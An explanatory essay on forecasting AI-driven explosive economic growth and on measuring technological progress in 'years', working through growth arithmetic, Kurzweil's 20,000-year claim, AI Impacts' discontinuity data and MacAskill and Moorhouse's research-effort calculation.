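# Forecasting explosive technological growth and measuring technological progress in years

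## What explosive growth means

Explosive growth is a hypothetical scenario in which the world economy grows about ten times as fast as it does now. World output now doubles in a little over twenty years. Under explosive growth it would double every two or three years, and one decade would bring roughly as much economic change as the last hundred years.

Most people who take explosive growth seriously expect artificial intelligence to cause it. The number of people currently limits how fast new ideas arrive, and software that could do the work of scientists, engineers and factory managers might lift that limit. Several forecasters have estimated when this might happen, either by extrapolating from thousands of years of history, building mathematical models of growth, or asking experts. A few state the result as an amount of progress ("a century in a decade") rather than a growth rate.

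### Output, productivity and doubling time

Economists measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the worldwide version of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), which summarizes his research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that GWP equals the number of people multiplied by their average income. So GWP can double because there are twice as many people, or because the same number of people earn twice as much on average.

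The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if that rate holds. For a growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which comes to 23 years at 3%. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage, which works well for slow growth but is less accurate for fast growth. At 30%, the shortcut gives 2.3 years, while the formula gives 2.6.

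Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of extra machines and extra hours of work, each weighted by its share of national income, from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns 40% of income. Capital then contributes 1.2 points and labour 0.6, which leaves 1.2 points of TFP growth. Researchers often treat this number as the pace of technological progress, but because it is a remainder, it also includes any errors in the other figures. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) reports that TFP growth in the United States rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell, averaging 1.0%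 a year from 2000 to 2014.

### Exponential, faster than exponential, hyperbolic

A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate stays the same, so that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account at 1% interest, although people often use the word to mean "very fast". If the growth rate keeps rising, the doublings get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula reaches infinity on a particular date, called a finite-time singularity.

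All three paths in the table start at 1 and take 20 years to double for the first time. Each entry is the number of years from the start until the quantity reaches a given size.

| Size reached | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 36.7 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 41.7 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 58.6 | 39.96 |
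| about 1 million | 400 | 72 | just under 40 |

On the hyperbolic path, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on. These times add up to 40 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 40. On the double exponential path, the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and the fourth a quarter. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date even though it grows faster and faster.

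David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the general rule as dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y is the size of the economy and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The growth rate is constant when B is zero, so growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and the solution is y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B), which goes to infinity as the date t approaches T. The hyperbolic column has B equal to 1. Double exponentials come from a different rule, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size. Roodman finds them in a model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee.

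Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without bound over time. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The paper also describes a single lasting increase to a higher constant growth rate, and gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over 2% a year. A large enough increase of this kind could also count as explosive, even without a mathematical singularity.

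Roodman himself writes that a projection of infinite output conflicts with the laws of physics, so the formula must stop being true some time before its singularity. The two accelerating growth curves are also hard to tell apart while growth is under way. In the table, they match exactly for the first two doublings and are only about four years apart after the fourth, even though only one of them reaches infinity at a finite date.

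### The long record in rough figures

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimates that gross world product (GWP) was $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars in 10,000 BCE, based on 4 million people at $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. His figure for 2019 is about $74 trillion. This is a roughly 46,000-fold increase, or between fifteen and sixteen doublings in twelve thousand years, and the last doubling took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Numbers for the distant past are educated guesses, but growth was clearly once far slower than it is now.

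Ten thousand years ago, by Davidson's reading of the estimates, the world economy took around 3,000 years to double, and it grew even more slowly among foragers before that. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so output growth was mostly population growth. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, lists the later doublings in a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*. Starting from the year 0, the first takes about 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next takes 200 years, ending in 1765, and the one after that takes 100. The doubling time falls to 40 years by 1900, and the fastest doubling on the list, 15 years, ends in 1975. The next two entries are 20 years and "more than 20". Christiano's source leaves out most of the benefit from new kinds of goods, which makes recent growth look slower than it does in official statistics.

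In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses Roodman's data to date when annual growth in gross world product first passed three thresholds: 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. Simply extrapolating this pattern would predict 30% annual growth within decades.

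Since 1900, however, world growth has averaged about 3% a year, and growth in the richest economies has been steadier. Economists call the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes the frontier, and for most of this period they use the United States to represent it. American output per person has grown at a nearly constant rate, by 1.7% a year since 1820 on Roodman's figures and by about 2% a year since 1870 on Davidson's. At 2%, income per person doubles every 35 years and rises about twentyfold in 150.

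The two records are consistent because they measure different things. GWP growth combines frontier growth per person with population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, which can copy methods already developed at the frontier. Population growth and catch-up can both slow. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, and catch-up growth ends once a country reaches the frontier. A conventional forecaster who extends the frontier record therefore expects world growth of perhaps 2.5% a year or less later this century.

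So a forecaster has to weigh a century and a half of steady, well-measured growth against ten thousand years of accelerating, badly measured growth. Davidson gives some weight to both. He gives more to the steady record when forecasting the near future, because its data are recent and better, and more to the accelerating record when forecasting further ahead. That seems reasonable as a starting point, though it doesn't establish when explosive growth would happen.

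### How fast counts as explosive

Davidson sets the bar at growth of GWP above 30% a year. He chose the number because it is ten times the modern average, and he concedes that it lies very far outside anything in the observed range. To give a feel for it, he notes that electrification took from about 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States, and that at ten times the speed it would have taken seven years. (By doubling times the speed-up is slightly under nine times, since 23 years shrinks to 2.6.)

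Nordhaus sets his threshold at 20% growth and calls crossing it "Singularity", but elsewhere in the same paper he uses the word for growth rates that rise without limit. An economy that grew at a steady 25% would pass his threshold but not Davidson's, and its growth rate would not keep rising.

Christiano's test instead concerns the order of events. To pin down what people mean by a "slow takeoff" of AI, he proposed asking whether world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If so, the world will see growth that is extreme by any past standard before growth becomes far more extreme. If not, output will go from something like normal growth to doubling within a year, with little in between. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such questions, quotes a companion version with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

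| Pace | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World average since 1900 | 3% | 23 years |
| Eight-year doubling | 9% | 8 years |
| Four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Nordhaus's threshold | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's threshold | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Two-year doubling | 41% | 2 years |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

A four-year doubling and Nordhaus's threshold are almost the same pace. How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the shape of growth. On the hyperbolic path in the earlier table, growth reaches 20% a year in year 34 and 30% a year within the next two years, so forecasters using either threshold would name nearly the same date. That path counts as slow by Christiano's test, although it gives only two years of warning between the end of its four-year doubling (year 36) and the start of its first one-year doubling (year 38). The double exponential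 path also counts as slow, but the same gap is about 25 years.

### Three events that need not share a date

A forecast of "explosive growth by 2045" could mean that AI will match human researchers, that technology will start to advance faster, or that measured output will start to grow faster. People often conflate these claims, and some definitions encourage it. For instance, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines "transformative AI" as AI that drives growth in gross world product (GWP) of 20–30% a year, so a forecast of when it will arrive combines a claim about what machines can do with a claim about economic growth.

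Davidson gives a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI will arrive early enough for growth to ramp up to 30% by 2100, and more than one third that explosive growth will follow if it does. Multiplying the two gives his headline figure of at least 10% for explosive growth this century. He is far from certain that explosive growth would follow because the economy needs more than research. In his account, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including starting businesses and running and upgrading factories, and any essential task that still needed a human could hold back the rest.

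Technology can also improve rapidly in one field while total output barely rises. Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American TFP growth slowed over the later decades of that period. His explanation is that people cannot eat electronic output and that production still needs labour, energy and materials, so cheap computing speeds up growth in the whole economy only if it can replace those other things.

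Measured output could also accelerate with no new inventions after full automation itself. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly scoreboard of economic indicators, output in a fully automated economy would grow in proportion to its stock of machines, even at a fixed level of technology. Growth would then be exponential, and it could be much faster than today's if the machines could build more of themselves quickly.

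The output date may be the wrong one to watch for warning of an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that a takeover might happen before GDP accelerates at all. The date when AI matches human researchers is less useful for forecasting incomes or tax revenue, which might not change until years later. In mid-2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff" across its twelve indicators, and rated the growth of both output and TFP as neutral. Those findings are direct evidence about the third event, but only indirect evidence about the other two.

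## Turning calendar time into years of progress

A claim such as "a century of progress in a decade" compares two rates of progress. To check it, a forecaster needs an indicator, such as gross world product or total factor productivity, and a baseline rate, which is how fast the indicator rose in some past period. The years of progress in a given change are the number of calendar years the indicator would take to change that much at the baseline rate.

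If the baseline is a steady percentage, the years compound, and the number of years of progress is

N = ln F / ln(1 + g)

where F is the factor by which the indicator rises in total and g is the baseline rate written as a fraction.

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is a 30% annual increase in world output. At that rate, output rises by a factor of 1.3^10, or 13.8, in a decade. At 3% a year, the average for world output since 1900, the same increase would take ln(13.8) / ln(1.03) = 2.62 / 0.0296, or about 89 years, so the decade contains 89 years of progress. A full century of progress in a decade would require growth of 34% a year.

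One calculation suggests that a large increase in research effort could raise TFP 50-fold. At a baseline growth rate of 1.25% a year, that rise would take ln(50) / ln(1.0125) = 3.91 / 0.01242, or about 315 years.

Both answers depend on the baseline. If TFP grows by only 1% a year, roughly the American average from 2000 to 2014, the same 50-fold rise becomes 393 years. A slower baseline converts the same future into more years of progress, so two forecasters can differ by decades or centuries while predicting identical technology. The baseline must also be a growth rate for the same indicator. Measuring a decade of 30% annual output growth against the 1.25% baseline for TFP gives 211 years, which is meaningless because output also grows when there are more people and more machines.

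### Equal percentages or equal amounts

The formula assumes that TFP normally grows by the same percentage every year. Suppose instead that it normally rises by the same amount every year. The number of years of progress is then (F − 1)/g, where g is the yearly increase as a fraction of the starting level. A 50-fold rise adds 49 times the starting level, which takes 3,920 years at 1.25% of that level per year, instead of 315. Constant percentage growth takes far fewer years because the yearly increases grow along with TFP, until the last ones are about 50 times as large as the first.

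The choice also changes how fast technology would have to move to fit a century into a decade:

| Indicator and baseline | Rise over a century | Yearly growth that fits it into a decade |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 3% a year | 19-fold | 34% |
| US income per person, 2% a year | 7.2-fold | 22% |
| TFP, 1.25% a year | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| TFP, equal steps of 1.25% of the starting level | 2.25-fold | 8% |

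Growth theory has nearly always assumed that TFP grows by the same percentage each year. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue that the data better fit growth by the same amount each year. In their additive model, next year's TFP is this year's plus a step and random noise. In the exponential model they compare it with, next year's TFP is this year's multiplied by a growth factor and random noise. Both the step and the growth factor may drift slowly over time.

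Exponential and linear growth produce similar TFP levels at first. At 2% growth, ten years of compounding raises TFP by 21.9%, while ten equal steps raise it by 20%. If noise typically moves measured TFP by 1%, the gap only becomes noticeable after about a decade. Jones and colleagues therefore tested forecasts ten years ahead, using American data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years 1942–46. For each year, they estimated the current step or growth rate from the data up to that year, forecast TFP a decade later, and scored each model by the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% probability of being right.

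Until about 1960, the two models scored about the same. From the 1970s the additive model scored better, and by 2022 it had nearly all of the weight. It also did better on a simpler test that ignores the probabilities and measures only the size of the forecast errors, with a mean squared error of 0.068 against 0.158 for the other model. The results were the same for shorter and longer forecast horizons, and for versions with sudden breaks in the trend.

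On these estimates, American TFP has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. By the late 1980s TFP had doubled, so the same yearly step was only 1.25% of the current level, and by 2019 it was about 0.9%. Economists have spent decades trying to explain this slowdown, which is expected if growth is additive. With an additive baseline, however, the number of years a given proportional rise takes depends heavily on the starting date. At the same yearly step, a 50-fold rise from the 2019 level would take about 5,500 years.

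The result extends beyond the United States. For 23 mostly rich countries since 1950, the additive model's typical ten-year error was between 26% and 81% of the exponential model's in every country but one. The exception is Greece in the table of errors but Ireland in the accompanying text. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan also followed roughly straight lines, even in their years of "miracle growth". China was ambiguous because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly. Professional forecasters in the United States also seem to expect little compounding, as their ten-year productivity forecasts since 1992 fit the additive model much better than the exponential one.

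The largest difficulty for the additive view is that the step has changed. In the American data it rose from about 2% of the 1890 level before the 1930s to about 7% by 1950, and neither model predicted this. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022), which first set out the idea, finds similar changes in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. So TFP has followed a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before, and over several centuries that is hard to tell from a curve. Explosive growth would be another change of slope, which the additive model can neither predict nor rule out.

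In the forum post *Report likelihood ratios*, Ege Erdil objected that Philippon's 2022 paper never stated how much more probable the data were under one model than under the other. A comment in the thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* argues that exponentials fit the longer record better in a fair comparison, and that the straight line wins on recent data mostly because of how each model treats noise. The 2026 paper answers part of this by reporting the missing ratios, and the test on the size of the misses removes most of the noise question. The paper does not show that straight lines fit the longer record better, and it acknowledges failing to reject a model with milder compounding. The abstract of a later version by Jones and colleagues is also more careful, calling growth "conditionally additive" and making its strongest claim only for the United States.

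The additive model looks like the better guide to the next ten or twenty years of TFP if nothing unusual happens. The evidence is much weaker for a 50-fold rise, since American TFP has not tripled since 1947 and both baselines have to be extrapolated far beyond the data. It seems best to treat 315 and 3,900 years as two descriptions of the same change. Anyone who quotes either figure should say which baseline it uses.

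### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

The best-known figure of this kind comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". The figure follows from the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100.

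Suppose the rate of progress starts at one year per calendar year and doubles every decade. The total over a century then depends on how one counts the progress within each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve, (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives a higher total, 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, because the rate reaches that value only at the end of the decade.

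Kurzweil does not spell out his sum, but his other figures suggest that he used end-of-decade rates. The essay also promises a century of progress in 25 calendar years, and Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, a public lecture, equated the next 90 years with 10,000. (The summary of the lecture has "the last 10,000 years", which can't be the same amount, since on his account progress was far slower for most of that time.)

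| Way of adding up | First 25 years | First 90 years | Whole century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start of each decade | 50 | 5,110 | 10,230 |
| Rate rising smoothly | 67 | 7,370 | 14,800 |
| Rate at the end of each decade | 100 | 10,220 | 20,460 |
| Kurzweil's figures | 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

If the rate rose smoothly, the first century of progress would take 30 years instead of 25, which is a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the doubling.

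Kurzweil bases the doubling on what he calls the paradigm shift rate, or how often one basic method replaces another. He writes that the first tools took tens of thousands of years, but that a paradigm shift took only a century or two by the year 1000 and a few years by 2001. He also judges that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more progress than the entire nineteenth. He attributes this acceleration to feedback, in which each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next.

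Kurzweil's firmest data are on computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Progress in computing did accelerate, but neither of two ways of measuring it fits his rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The number of doublings per year tripled in the half century after 1950, whereas the rule would have multiplied it by 32. Calculations per second grew far faster than the rule, because a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. The ten-year doubling therefore depends on Kurzweil's judgement of what counts as a paradigm shift.

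*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues against the claim by extending it into the past. If the rate has always doubled every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 brought as much progress as all of human history before it, which the post considers absurd. Kurzweil's account partly avoids this objection, because in it the acceleration was slower in the past. He puts the whole twentieth century at about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, whereas a constant ten-year doubling would give only 14. But even on his figure, the 1990s would account for more than a quarter of the century's progress. No broad economic indicator shows this pattern. American TFP growth peaked in the 1950s, and in the additive account the yearly increases have stayed about the same size since then.

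### Doublings and patent ages

A forecaster can avoid choosing a baseline by counting economic doublings. A decade at 30% growth contains 3.8 doublings of output, and a 50-fold rise in anything contains 5.6. Multiplying doublings by the baseline doubling time gives the same answers as before, so 3.8 doublings at 23.4 years each make 89 years. Doublings are convenient for very long histories because no single baseline would suit both the Middle Ages and the present. But they still assume that equal percentage increases are equal progress. The doubling of world output that took about a thousand years from the year 0 counts as much as one that took 15 years in the twentieth century, although the earlier one added very little output by modern standards.

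Patents offer a more direct view of technology because they cite the earlier inventions they build on. *Measuring the Pace of Technological Progress* (Kayal, 1999) uses the technology cycle time, which is the median age of the patents cited on a patent's front page. New generations of technology are replacing old ones faster in a field where most inventions improve on work from three years ago than in one where most improve on work from fifteen years ago.

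Kayal calculated cycle times from American patents for semiconductors and superconductors between 1974 and 1994 and compared them with specialists' accounts of the two fields. The specialists described progress in superconductors as slow until 1986, when researchers discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, and fast after that. The patent data fit this account, as cycle times for the high-temperature materials fell from 10.2 years in 1989 to 3.9 in 1994, while those for the older low-temperature materials stayed near 7 until a drop to 5 in the last year. The series for the new materials starts with an odd value of 1.8 years in 1988. Some other results did not match the specialists' accounts. In the mid-1970s both fields had about the same cycle time, although superconductors should have been much slower, and Germany's semiconductor patents did not show the European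 recovery that one specialist had described.

A country can have a short cycle time without being ahead. From 1989 to 1994, South Korea and Taiwan had the shortest cycle times in semiconductors, around four years, compared with 5.5 for the United States. Kayal interprets this as latecomers leapfrogging to recent methods. The measure is also hard to convert into years of progress. Dividing ten years by the 1994 cycle times gives roughly two and a half generations of high-temperature superconductors and two of the older kind, but cycle time doesn't measure how much better each generation is than the last. Many inventions are never patented, and patents can cover anything from a small part to an entire system, so Kayal recommends the measure for narrow fields, where patents are easier to compare.

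### Jumps ahead of trend

AI Impacts uses years of progress to measure sudden advances. Its researchers wanted to know how often technology leaps far ahead of its past trend, because such a leap in AI would leave little time to prepare. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A trend has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and since five years have passed, the machine is 95 years ahead of trend.

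This is the additive conversion minus the elapsed time. If the baseline is instead exponential, growing by a third of a percent a year (2 units on 600), the same machine is only 81 years ahead. The researchers chose between the two shapes by eye, leaning towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. They counted a jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point could not plausibly belong to it.

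AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. It lists 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 exceed a century, but many of these come from patchy data. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them all:

- the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BCE), in the height of structures
- the SS *Great Eastern* (1858), in the size of ships
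- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), in the speed of a short message
- the Paris Gun (1918), in the altitude reached by man-made objects
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), in the speed of crossing the ocean
- the George Washington Bridge (1931), in bridge span
- nuclear weapons (1945), in explosive power per unit of weight
- the first intercontinental missile (1957), in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
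- the superconductor YBCO (1987), in the temperature at which superconduction occurs

Some of the jumps are enormous, but their size depends on the indicator. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of trend. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace (2020), summarizing the project's findings, calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

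How many years early a technology is can depend heavily on the trend used as the baseline, as the *Great Eastern* shows. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on a linear or exponential trend it was around 400 years early. But the warships that supplied the trend had grown in a way closer to a hyperbola, with a singularity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, Grace finds that the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Even a far larger ship could not have been much earlier by this measure, because the curve reaches infinite size at the singularity. In fact, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

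About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers looked for technologies that people remembered as sudden. Even in this sample, such jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average. Penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis, and chess programs and particle accelerators had no jumps of that size either.

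A jump can also mark the start of a faster trend. After the 1987 superconductor, which was 140 years ahead of trend, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 before. Kayal found the same acceleration in the patents. A search for jumps in annual figures could miss explosive growth altogether, even if that growth lasted a decade and transformed the world economy. A year of 30% output growth contains 8.9 years of progress at 3%, so it is 7.9 years ahead of trend, which is below the ten-year threshold for a jump.

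### Adding fields together

Each of these conversions starts from a single indicator, but technology is made up of many fields that advance at different speeds. *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), compares the usual indicators and finds that they give different results. Computing power was rising exponentially, patents were rising much more slowly, and output growth was lacklustre. Energy use also ignores efficiency, so driving counts as more advanced than taking a faster train that uses less energy. Productivity is the broadest measure, but it averages industries that may be moving in opposite directions, and it doesn't capture quality improvements well because they are hard to quantify, such as how much more comfortable a modern car is than a Model T.

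Any overall figure therefore needs weights, and the result can depend heavily on them. Suppose that technology consists of two fields, each of which normally improves by 1% a year. For one decade, the first improves by 30% a year while the second stays at 1%. By the normal rate, the first gains 264 years of progress and the second gains 10. The weighted average is 23 years if the first field has a weight of 5%, and 137 years if it has a weight of 50%. For the average to reach 100 years, the first field needs a weight of at least about 35%.

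TFP weights fields by market value, so each counts for roughly as much as its share of the economy. This suits a forecast of incomes, but it suits a forecast of military power or scientific knowledge much less, because a small industry can matter a great deal to either. Kurzweil gives no weights for his paradigm shifts, so a reader who thinks the World Wide Web mattered less than electric light cannot adjust the total.

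## How much research effort makes a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculated the 50-fold rise in TFP that converts to 315 years of progress. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" defines a "century in a decade" as ten years that bring all the scientific, technical and intellectual developments one would expect by 2125 if progress continued at about the rate of the last century. To convey the pace, the paper replays history from 1925 at ten times the speed, so that people walk on the moon in mid-1929 and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. The decade would begin soon after AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers, which the paper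 considers likely within twenty years of 2025.

Their calculation uses a narrower definition that measures progress by TFP. At the baseline growth rate of 1.25% a year, a century of progress is a 3.5-fold rise in TFP. A new theorem or theory of ethics counts as progress under the verbal definition, but it raises TFP only if it helps people produce more.

### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the technology already reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard one:

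growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by TFP, and S is research effort, measured in researchers. If both start at 1, the constant α is the starting growth rate of 1.25%. The exponents λ and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68%, and multiplying it by 100 makes progress 32 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances because people tend to find the easy ones first, which economists call "fishing out". With β at 2.4, doubling TFP cuts the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by more than 80%.

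Progress can still be steady if research effort keeps growing. TFP growth then settles at the rate where the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty, which is λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If effort grows by 4% a year, TFP grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as the normal path.

### From ten times the pace to 620 times the effort

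Fitting a century into a decade means progressing ten times as fast for ten years. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiplying the pace by ten at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times as many researchers.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up.
3. Ten years of 40% growth multiply effort by 28.9. Together with the initial jump, that makes about 620.

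Effort would not actually jump at the start, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also solved the equation numerically. They found that effort would have to roughly double every year, a 1,024-fold rise over the decade.

Both figures are slightly low. Research effort rises 50-fold over a century of ordinary progress (1.04^100), but only 29-fold over ten years at 40% growth. After the initial jump, effort has to grow by 48% a year to match the century, which brings the total rise to about 1,090-fold. If effort instead rises smoothly from its starting level, it has to grow by 120% a year because the early years contribute little. The table shows the equation's results for several paths when TFP and effort both change continuously.

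| Growth of research effort | Total rise in effort | Rise in TFP | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.5-fold | 1.13-fold | 10 |
| 21.5-fold jump, then 40% a year | 620-fold | 3.1-fold | 90 |
| Doubling every year | 1,024-fold | 2.8-fold | 82 |
| 120% a year | 2,650-fold | 3.5-fold | 100 |
| Fivefold every year | 10 million-fold | 33-fold | 280 |
| 25-fold every year | 100 trillion-fold | 3,800-fold | 660 |

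### The conservative case

The last two rows are the conservative and aggressive scenarios in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems could do is growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power to run them grows 2.5-fold and their efficiency about tenfold. The conservative scenario assumes that this growth slows after AI matches human researchers, that power shortages prevent larger training runs, and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own development. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

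They report that this would raise TFP around 50-fold, or more than 300 years of progress. The equation as printed gives a 33-fold rise and 280 years. Calculating in one-year steps, using the level of effort at the end of each year, gives 49-fold and 313 years, which may be how they arrived at 50. Like the discrepancy in Kurzweil's sum, this one matters little, because even with half as many doublings, effort would rise 3,200-fold and the decade would contain about 103 years of progress.

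The aggressive scenario ends with ten million times as much research effort as the conservative one but yields only about 2.4 times as many years of progress. In this equation, each extra year of progress requires roughly 4% more effort at any scale, so even a large error in the forecast of AI effort has a fairly small effect on the number of years.

A larger worry is that the equation has to be applied far beyond the scale of research for which anyone has data. There are roughly ten million human researchers today, and multiplying them by ten million gives the equivalent of a hundred trillion, or more than ten thousand for every person alive.

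### Where the two exponents come from

The exponents come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which splits economic growth into the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each. The paper found that research effort had risen and productivity had fallen in one industry after another. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

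For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite their estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, β would have to be 3.1 to explain why TFP did not accelerate. If λ is 0.75, some of the lost productivity comes from duplication instead, and β falls to 2.4. (MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that effort rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. That does not match 4.3% a year, which gives a 36-fold rise by 2015.)

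λ is hard to measure because research effort and technology rose together, so the same record fits either more duplication or harder ideas. Bloom and colleagues assumed 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication is really a decline in average ability, since the most able people become researchers first. AI researchers would not have this decline, so λ might be closer to 1 for them. The choice of λ makes little difference as long as β is changed to match, because the result depends mainly on the ratio of the two, which comes from how fast TFP grew relative to research effort. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the conservative case gives about 55-fold TFP and a little over 300 years of progress.

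Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that the effective number of researchers, a measure of research effort, is research spending divided by a scientist's wage. Unlike a headcount, it also reflects spending on equipment and materials.

### Does TFP measure research output?

Economists mostly accept that research effort has risen faster than results. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. Economists disagree about whether this means ideas have become harder to find.

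Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure progress by percentage growth. In Clancy's example of American corn, agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around 100 to around 150. Annual growth therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%, which Bloom and colleagues count as declining research productivity. Critics reply that the same effort kept producing the same gain. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of their study, similarly questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark.

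The effect still belongs in the forecast despite this objection. In the idea production function, constant research effort raises TFP by the same amount each year when β is exactly 1. When β is 2.4, each doubling of TFP makes the yearly increase from the same effort 62% smaller. So if TFP is a fair measure of research output, research across the whole economy has become harder in absolute terms too. This is compatible with Philippon's finding that American TFP has risen by roughly equal steps, because research effort grew many times over in the same period.

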